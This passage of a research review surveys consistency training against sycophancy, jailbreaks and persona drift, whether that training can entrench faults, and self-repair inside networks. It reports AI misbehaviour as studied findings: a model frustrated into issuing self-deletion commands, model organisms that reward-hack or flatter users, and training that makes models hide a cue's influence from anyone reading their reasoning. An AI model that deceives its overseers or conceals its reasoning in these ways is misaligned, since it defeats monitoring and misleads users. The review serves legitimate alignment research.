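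Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that the methods have more in common. They trained two small models on the same 1,213 questions, using BCT, ACT, AttCT and a fourth method that uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer. After training, the researchers reset those heads to their values on the prompt without the suggestion, which corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that suggestions still caused. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. All four methods had therefore left the pathway through those heads in place and reduced how strongly it affected the answer.

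A weakened pathway can still cause errors when the cue moves. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. Each method removed 80% to 100% of the cue's harmful influence when the test cue was also at the start, but ACT and AttCT removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. In the example, moving "I like answer A" from the beginning to the end could bring back most of the sycophancy. Using training cues in four positions made BCT work at the end of the prompt too, but halved its benefit at the start on one of the two models.

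### Training on the model's own replies

BCT trains a model on text that it would write after the clean prompt. In use, though, the model continues text that it has written after the wrapped prompt, and if that text starts badly, BCT hasn't prepared it for what comes next. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this as follows:

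1. The model writes a reply to the wrapped prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the clean prompt and calculates how probable each token of that reply would have been.
3. Training makes tokens less likely if the model favours them more than the teacher does, and more likely if it favours them less.
4. The model writes new replies with its updated weights, and the process repeats.

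The score for each token is

δₜ = log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model answers A with probability 0.6 after the user's remark, and the teacher answers A with probability 0.05 without it. The score is ln(0.6/0.05), or 2.5, for A, and ln(0.4/0.95), or −0.9, for B. The average score, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is about 1.1. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the teacher, which is zero only when their probabilities match.

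Han and colleagues compared this on-policy training with BCT on three models. Before training, the models chose the user's suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and on-policy training to 8.1%. Most of that 8.1% consists of mistakes the models would have made anyway, since the suggestion added only 1 to 3 percentage points after on-policy training.

The methods were almost equally good at stopping a fixed set of jailbreaks, so the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on 97% of harmful requests against the undefended models, about 5% after BCT and almost none after on-policy training. (The paper's abstract implies 13% for BCT, but the results for the individual models don't support that.)

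BCT also damaged other abilities more than on-policy training did. After jailbreak training with BCT, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training preserved much more. Such a severe collapse is unlikely to be typical of BCT, which hardly changed exam accuracy in Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy tests. But on-policy training takes more computation, because the model has to write new replies at every step.

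The same procedure can teach a model to act as if a helpful cue were present. In one example, the teacher's prompt includes a warning that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model's prompt contains only a request for a snack recipe. Training on such pairs made models more likely to mention hazards without a reminder, including hazards in areas the training hadn't covered. One of the three models also became less helpful on similar questions that involved no danger.

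### Keeping a model in character

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its trained default character during a conversation. Shah, in *Gemma Gets Help*, treats it as another failure of consistency, with the conversation as the wrapper. He tested Gemma 3 27B, which becomes increasingly frustrated when a user keeps rejecting its answers. A simulated user replied to every answer, right or wrong, with a neutral message such as "that's not right, try again". After 20 rounds, another model rated 62% of replies in ordinary chats and 89% of replies to maths puzzles as clearly frustrated. Some replies referred to the model as "this unit" instead of using the first person. When the researchers told the model that it could issue a command to delete itself, it issued the command in over 40% of conversations.

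Shah first rewrote the model's earlier replies to sound calm, but the frustration returned within five to seven rounds. He then tried BCT. He collected 1,868 frustrated replies and paired the conversation before each one with a calm reply as the training target. The target was usually the model's own answer to the original question when asked without the rest of the conversation, though another model sometimes edited its tone.

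Gautam and colleagues compared the result with the activation-based methods and with ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions.

| Training of Gemma 3 27B | Frustrated replies at round 20, chats | Frustrated replies at round 20, maths | Conversations with self-deletion, chats / maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 89% | 42% / 47% |
| General instructions | 78% | 47% | 18% / 9% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 2% / 0% |
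| ACT | 90% | 87% | 45% / 39% |
| AttCT | 85% | 91% | 37% / 43% |
| MLPCT | 89% | 95% | 32% / 36% |

The activation-based methods failed because the clean prompt contains only the first question, so most of a long conversation has no counterpart in it. BCT doesn't need one because it specifies the reply directly.

These results show that BCT prevents frustration, but not that a model can recover from it, because the trained model never became frustrated in the tests. They also do not show whether it still corrects itself when the user's objection is sound. The 14-percentage-point rise in the influence of misleading arguments on its answers gives some reason for concern.

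Effects on other kinds of pressure were mixed. The model's refusal rate on harmful ClearHarm requests rose from 49% to 87%, although training on general instructions alone raised it to 65%. In their main text, Gautam and colleagues describe the 49% and 87% as attack success rates, which would mean the model got worse. They also say in their online summary, *two more methods for consistency training and some new ways*, that jailbreak refusal got worse. But their appendix and Shah's post both define the figures as refusals, so the training almost certainly helped.

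Resistance to harmful personas depended on where the persona facts appeared in the prompt, as it did for Gupta and colleagues' cues. The researchers gave the model biographical facts about figures such as dictators and scored how well its answers matched ordinary human values, out of 100. Frustration training raised the average score from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after.

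Training directly on personas worked much better, at least when the facts came first. Before BCT, a Gemma model given 32 facts in the prompt adopted the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it adopted none of the 44 identities in the test. These included Marie Curie and Mozart, whom it had always played before, so the training also removed harmless role-play that might be useful to, for example, a school that wanted pupils to interview historical figures.

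### Who decides that a cue is irrelevant?

The developer decides which cues count as irrelevant by choosing which prompts to pair. Neither BCT nor ACT checks whether the wrapper changes the request. Han and colleagues give a jailbreak example in which the clean prompt asks for a phishing scam script and the wrapped prompt asks for a film scene in which someone attempts such a scam. They count a refusal as correct in both cases. A screenwriter might have an honest reason to want the scene, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn to always ignore fictional framing.

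A user's opinion can also be evidence. Suppose a model is 60% confident in B on a question with two options, and a user who is right about such questions 90% of the time says A. If their errors are independent, the model's odds of 1.5 to 1 for B and the user's odds of 9 to 1 for A combine to 6 to 1 for A, so the model should switch. If the question were 2+2 and the model were 99.9% confident in B, the same calculation would give odds of 111 to 1 for B. Consistency training teaches the model to ignore the user in both cases, which is right for the sum but wrong for the harder question.

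Gupta and colleagues tested whether this training also makes models ignore correct suggestions. They took questions that the models got wrong on their own and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both much less, and correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Most earlier tests had used only wrong suggestions, so they couldn't detect this excessive invariance.

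Their test is demanding, because a bare "I believe the answer is B" gives a model no way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one unless it already has some idea of the answer. But the researchers tried to teach models the difference with two versions of BCT. One shifted the targets towards the suggested answer, as if the user were right 80% of the time. The other used the correct answers to decide when the model should follow the suggestion. Both mostly weakened the models' resistance to wrong suggestions without making them selective.

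Reinforcement learning may do better. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers whether the suggestion was right or wrong. The models' performance did not drop when the suggestion was right. However, this approach needs an answer key, and consistency training was meant to work without one.

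## When consistency training makes a fault more stable

Training without an answer key works only if the model's own behaviour is worth copying. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested cases where it isn't. They argue that consistency training tends to suppress brittle faults, which come and go when the prompt or the sampling changes, but can strengthen coherent ones, which take much the same form every time. For example, if a chatbot flatters its user in nine replies out of ten, the easiest way to make it fully consistent is to make it flatter in the tenth too.

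### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani worked with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular fault so that researchers can study it. They made 108 of them from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking: the model exploits flaws in the grading of a task, for example by writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect.
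- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, makes the model misbehave much more broadly.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

BCT and ACT were two of the seven methods. The other five collect the faulty model's replies to new prompts and then fine-tune the same model on them. They differ in which replies they use:

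- Self-confidence takes the one of three replies to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.
- Diverse decoding produces three replies with different sampling procedures and takes the one that a separate ranking model prefers.
- Multi-view keeps a reply only if the model gives an equivalent answer when it reasons step by step or writes in a structured format.
- Self-refinement has the model review its draft and uses the rewritten version.
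- Self-rewarding attaches the model's own score, from 0 to 5, to its reply.

The table covers the five models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Each percentage is the share of training runs in which the fault became less common, so 50% would suggest no systematic effect. The figure in brackets is the average change in the fault's rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
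|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
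| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |

With the five methods that train on collected replies, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. With self-confidence, it fell in 3 of 25 runs (12%). Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell more often than not across all seven methods, and spurious correlations showed no overall trend.

ACT and BCT produced the largest changes, but these changes are also the hardest to interpret. Models trained with these methods scored 28% and 26% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. A model too damaged to answer exam questions may also be too damaged to hack a test or correct a user's arithmetic. Neither method did such damage in the sycophancy tests by Irpan and colleagues, so the damage probably comes from how Africa and Mani ran the training. One possible cause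 is that they seem to have recalculated the clean targets at every step from the model being trained, whereas Irpan and colleagues took them from the model before training.

The average rise in sycophancy from the other five methods comes almost entirely from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training as an assistant. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, while sycophancy in the version trained to follow instructions fell by 0.2. The average rise over all five models was about 4.2 points, so the other four must have averaged about 0.3. The share of runs doesn't show this, because it counts a tiny rise, or no change, the same as a large rise. Africa and Mani conclude that training with human feedback protects a model against this effect, but they compared only one pair of models.

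The pattern also changed with model size. In two 70B models, the five methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs for that fault, by 23 points on average, and reduced emergent misalignment in all ten of its runs, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently. However, they made only one model organism per fault from each 70B model, so the ten reward-hacking runs tested only two reward-hacking models.

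### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Some of these methods generate k replies, score them and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of a reply being faulty never falls as its score rises, the selected reply is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing k never lowers that likelihood. If the probability never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

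The proof uses the fact that the best of k scores tends to be higher than a single score. This holds because the probability that all k scores are at most t is P(S ≤ t)ᵏ, which is no larger than P(S ≤ t). The selected reply's fault rate is the average of η over these best scores, so selection cannot lower the fault rate if η increases with the score, or raise it if η decreases.

Suppose 30% of a model's replies are faulty and k is 3. If faulty replies always score higher than sound ones, the selected reply is faulty whenever at least one of the three is, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. If faulty replies always score lower, the selected reply is faulty only when all three are, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%.

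| Faulty replies | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always score higher | 30% | 65.7% | 97.2% |
| Score the same on average, with no link between score and fault | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Always score lower | 30% | 2.7% | 0.0006% |

Majority voting has a similar weakness. Some training methods sample many answers and treat the most common one as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, more samples make the vote steadier but can't correct a wrong majority. If a model is right 40% of the time, a vote of three samples is right 35% of the time and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

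### Selection or self-training?

Africa and Mani's proposition is sound but doesn't explain most of their results. When they sorted replies into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points between groups. For reward hacking in a 70B model, for example, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection alone could hardly have moved the rate outside that range, yet training often changed it by much more.

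They therefore tested training without selection. Greedy self-training generates one reply per prompt, choosing the most probable token at each step, and trains the model on it. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment in 80%, by 0.8 points. Both results are close to the averages for the five methods above, so most of the suppression seems to come from training on the model's own output rather than from selecting the best of it. The exception is diverse decoding, which reduced reward hacking by 29 points more than greedy self-training did on the same models.

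Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points under greedy self-training but rose by about 4 points on average under the five methods, which suggests that scoring or refining the replies contributes to the rise. This evidence is weaker because only multi-view training differed significantly from greedy self-training in a direct comparison, and most of the five methods also sample replies more randomly, which could itself contribute to the rise.

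Africa and Mani also varied k from 1 to 16 for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. A single reply (k = 1) worked best for two methods and almost best for the third, though the differences were small. The largest reduction, 22%, appears to be relative to a starting rate of 22.8%, so hacking fell only to about 18%.

The source of the replies mattered more than their number. When replies from an 8B model without the fault replaced half of the training data, the reduction in hacking doubled from 19.5% to 39%. Replies from a stronger 70B model nearly eliminated the reduction, which fell from 24.9% to 2.4%. The 19.5% and 24.9% figures both come from training with no replies replaced, so a gap of about 5 points can arise without any difference in method.

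It remains unclear why self-training suppresses one fault and not another. Initial frequency can't be the whole explanation, because reward hacking and sycophancy started at nearly the same average rate, 76% and 78%. Africa and Mani suggest that the difference lies in how coherent the fault is. They found that when an 8B and a 70B model answered the same prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their replies was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic replies followed a template of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely.

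That comparison measures whether two models resemble each other, not whether one model's fault persists when the prompt changes. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure each fault's stability before training and predict whether training will strengthen or weaken it. Otherwise, they might call a fault coherent simply because training strengthened it.

### How well do artificial faults represent real ones?

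The sycophantic model organisms learned their fault from about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. They then agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average. Deployed models are usually less extreme. For example, the models that Irpan and colleagues trained usually answered clean prompts without sycophancy, so those answers were mostly good training targets.

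A fault learned recently from a small dataset may also be unusually easy to remove, in which case any further training would weaken it. Africa and Mani didn't include a control trained on unrelated text, so some of the suppression they attribute to consistency training could be ordinary forgetting.

But ordinary models have coherent faults too. In Golsefid's tests, three of four models nearly always returned a number when a problem's premise was impossible. Training such a model to agree with itself on those problems would reinforce the mistake. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in five ordinary instruction-tuned models trained by majority vote on a mixture of maths problems and jailbreak prompts. Models that mostly refused the jailbreaks usually came to refuse more, and one that mostly complied with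 one set of them came to comply more, but another that had mostly complied with that set ended up refusing all of it. Khattar and colleagues suggest that refusals win votes easily because they tend to end in the same words.

The experiments with model organisms show that consistency training can entrench a fault, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often this will happen in deployed models. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives its developers, though they expect it to be a coherent fault.

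### Correcting the target first

Irpan and colleagues had already warned that their methods could make a model "consistently unsafe". They avoided this by keeping only prompts on which the model originally behaved safely. This filtering gives up part of the method's advantage, because a person or another model has to decide which replies are safe.

Africa and Mani say this difference in starting points explains why their sycophancy results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the replies used as targets often contained the fault. This explanation makes sense for self-training on prompts in which a user proposes an answer, but less so for BCT and ACT. The clean prompt in their example asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and mentions no one's opinion, so the model has nobody to agree with. Damage to the model's arithmetic seems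 a more likely cause.

They advise against treating a larger k as a safeguard. They recommend removing coherent faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and retesting the model afterwards at the size that will be deployed. One of their results supports retesting. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how much help a model gives with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the original fault had become rarer.

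Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, show how correcting the target first can work. They fine-tuned three models on harmful advice about extreme sports, with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described the bad behaviour. The models learned to associate the behaviour with that prompt and almost never misbehaved without it. With the prompt restored, 29% to 40% of answers were misaligned. Gautam and Shah then used BCT to train each model on about 200 of its own replies given without the prompt, and misalignment with the prompt fell to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead removed only part of the problem. Replying to a comment, they agreed that the trained models might also ignore legitimate instructions to give harmful advice, for example in fiction.

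### Hiding the influence of a cue

Consistency training can also make a fault harder to detect. A BCT target never mentions the user's suggestion, because the model wrote it from a prompt that didn't contain one. Training therefore discourages replies that mention the suggestion, such as "the user prefers B", as well as replies that follow it. A model could learn to stop mentioning the suggestion while still being influenced by it. Researchers call this obfuscation, and it matters because people and monitoring software often read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer.

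Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, propose matching only how often a behaviour occurs. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample 128 replies to the clean prompt and 128 to the prompt with the cue.
2. Mark each reply T = 1 if it chooses the suggested answer and T = 0 if it doesn't.
3. Calculate the share of replies that choose it with the cue, p, and without it, q.
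4. Use reinforcement learning to train the model on the cued replies, with reward r = −(p − q)(T − p).

Suppose the model chooses the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without it. With the cue, a reply that chooses the suggested answer gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and any other reply gets −0.35 × (−0.4), or +0.14. If the rate with the cue falls to 10%, the rewards shrink to −0.045 and +0.005, and at 5% they are zero. The reward is the same whether or not the reasoning mentions the cue.

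Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, then tested both models on that cue and five others, using difficult exam questions. On the training cue, BCT and rate matching both reduced switches to the suggested answer, and BCT reduced them more. On the other five cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only rate matching reduced the average for gpt-oss. BCT made gpt-oss more likely to stick with a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

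The researchers also checked how often the models mentioned the cue when it had apparently changed their answer. BCT substantially reduced this rate for both models, on the training cue and on average across the others. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce it on any of the other five cues, though it did on the training cue for gpt-oss. A control version of BCT that used two copies of the clean prompt left the rate close to its original level, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause BCT's reduction.

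Some of this drop could be an artefact of sampling only one answer per prompt, which made some switches random. A model has no reason to mention a cue that didn't affect it. If BCT removed switches caused by the cue, a larger share of the remaining ones would be random, and mentions would fall without any obfuscation. But for gpt-oss, BCT reduced mentions of the other five cues without reducing the average number of switches, which is better evidence that the model was hiding their influence.

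Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it had to generate 16,384 replies to them. It also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. If nearly every reply that mentions the cue also follows it, penalising replies for following the cue will also discourage mentioning it. The method also has the problem that Africa and Mani identified, because it pulls the model towards the clean prompt's rate even when that rate is a fault.

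## How models recover from disturbances inside the network

Consistency training prepares a model for a disturbance by changing its weights in advance. Models can also recover from some disturbances while they run, including ones they weren't trained to handle. Some of this recovery happens within a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces the next token. Some takes more than one pass, because the model has to write something wrong and then read it.

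### Removing a component

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the network uses the total to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A researcher can therefore calculate how much one attention head or MLP layer adds directly to the correct token's logit, which is called the component's direct effect. The researcher can also ablate the component, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its output on an unrelated text, and measure how far the logit falls after the later layers have run.

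Ablation ought to do at least as much harm as the direct effect suggests, since later layers may rely on the missing output. Often it does less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the difference self-repair:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

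In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how a Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights compensates for the loss of a layer. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers also lowered the logit of the model's preferred token less than they had before the ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

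Earlier researchers had attributed this recovery to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They conjecture, but did not test, that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that can work without them.

### Why the repair is partial and noisy

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the correct token's logit recovered almost none of its loss, while on others it ended up higher than before the ablation.

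Part of the repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no later component has changed its output. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

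Another part of the recovery comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the prompt.

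"Repair" overstates what anti-erasure does. The head and the neuron together made a net contribution of 0.3x before the ablation, and all of it was lost. The other 0.7x never reached the output even before the ablation. The term better fits attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla model, which supplied something new. The 70% figure combines both kinds of response, and by layer 23 of 32, where the response was most predictable, nearly all of it came from MLP layers subtracting less.

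### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked whether the later components react to damage at all. A backup that switches on when a signal disappears should stay inactive until the signal is weak and then become more active, whereas the response of a counterweight that always opposes the signal in proportion should change linearly with signal strength. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two because it tests only one signal strength.

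They therefore changed the signal in steps. Four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value they took on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). Over this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to

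E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. If own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −2 normally and −0.5 at the midpoint. An ablation that removed the signal would record this as 1.5 units of repair, although the component had followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to each component's contribution at three doses predicted its contribution at two other doses with a median error of 9% of the component's range. The same linear relationship held for seven of ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the task where researchers had first noticed self-repair, and all seven counteracted the signal.

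This is good evidence against a damage detector in the components tested. But Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights link them to words for truth and falsity, and their main experiments covered only one-word verdicts. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does.

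Components also commonly oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, a layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled the earlier layer's output, the opposition grew. When they removed that output, the next layer often added to the stream in the missing direction instead. Models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%.

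### Less repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repair changes with model size. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be Mary. Some attention heads retrieve that name, and later copy-suppression heads lower its logit. The researchers ablated retrieval heads in six Pythia models until they had removed roughly 0.8 from the right name's lead over the wrong one.

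| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Lead actually lost | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models ended with a slightly larger lead than they started with. One reason is that the suppression heads in the smallest model normally subtract about 1.1 from the lead, compared with only 0.2 in the largest model. When the retrieved name disappears, these heads subtract less, so the lead can rise more in the smallest model.

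Large models still adjust in ways that help. When the researchers prevented selected backup heads in the 12B model from adjusting, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88, slightly more than the contribution they had removed. The trend comes from a single task and models of at most 12 billion weights, although rounding the weights of the retrieval heads produced a similar trend. Even with these limits, the trend is a reason not to assume that today's much larger models repair themselves better.

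### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Removing the first layer was disastrous, but the middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

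Much of this robustness may be passive, with no response to the damage. The residual stream carries earlier results past a missing layer, so deleting a layer removes its contribution and leaves the others in place. Lad and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble whose members vote on the output. This would be closer to Ashby's example of passive defence, the tortoise's shell, than to his example of active defence, the fencer's parry.

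Next-token accuracy also overstates how well the models hold up over a long answer. If a damaged model picks the same token as the original model 95% of the time, independently at each step, it has a 0.6% chance of reproducing 100 tokens. Many of the changed tokens will be harmless in a summary, but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing even one layer can sharply reduce scores on maths and coding, while summarisation stays largely stable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that shallow layers matter most for likelihood scores and deeper ones for reasoning, so a test based on likelihood can make the deeper layers look redundant.

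The position of the missing layers matters as well as their number. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), the model LLaDA kept 94% of its maths score after losing eight layers chosen to avoid long gaps, but only 40% when the eight could be consecutive. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), skipping or repeating a block that included layer 6 made a 36-layer model fail. Skipping layers after the 25th made little difference, and repeating layers 18 to 22 helped slightly. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also reports gains on simple reasoning tasks from repeating four middle layers.

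Whether two layers appear interchangeable depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests, one that overwrites a layer with a copy of another and one that exchanges the two. In Qwen3-8B, the tests gave different results for which layers were safe to remove, and removing layers based on the exchange test did several times less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of test made almost no difference.

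### Recovering from a damaged prompt

A network can also repair disturbances in its input while processing it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences, using only uncorrupted examples. The models could often still give the right next number after the researchers overwrote some of the earlier numbers.

To find where this happened, Garg and Beck ran the damaged sequence and pasted in activations from the clean one, a few positions at a time. In the first layer of the larger model, restoring a damaged position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the undamaged positions had more effect, because the network had moved the relevant information out of the damaged ones. In the last layers, almost all the effect came from restoring the position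 where the model makes its prediction.

They also tested five chat models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights on prompts with missing, replaced or misspelt words. A simple classifier used the activations after the first block to predict which prompts would fail. Given one prompt that failed and one that didn't, it rated the failing one as riskier 78% of the time. Early activations therefore contain some information about whether a prompt will fail, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information to correct itself.

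### Restarting an answer under steering

In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model writes. The disturbance continues for the whole reply, so the model has many tokens in which to respond. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models could get back to the question under such pressure:

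1. They wrote 38 prompts asking for everyday explanations, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation.
2. For each trial they chose an unrelated direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, called latents. One latent stood for body positions, for example.
3. They added this direction at every token. They set its strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering produced gibberish.
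4. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each reply into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right".

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of all trials. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families improved between attempts in under 1% of trials. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. In one successful case, the model answered a question about probability by describing standing and sitting. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sound explanation, which still included a stray reference to optics.

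Instructing the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its success rate to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but no more likely to help. Fine-tuning an 8B model on invented examples of self-correction had the same limitation.

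McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network involved in restarts, and found 26 latents that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting these latents to zero cut restarts by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while doing the same to randomly chosen similar latents did not reduce them. About half of the 26 were no more active, or were less active, on off-topic text, so it would be wrong to call them an off-topic detector. On 20 new prompts, setting them to zero also appeared to reduce successful restarts, but only from 12 to 9, with about 240 trials per condition.

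### What the restart depends on

A restart might mean the model had detected the interference in its own activations. To test this, the researchers began the same model's answers with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies, with steering off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same source prompts with steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes both restarting and recovering harder.

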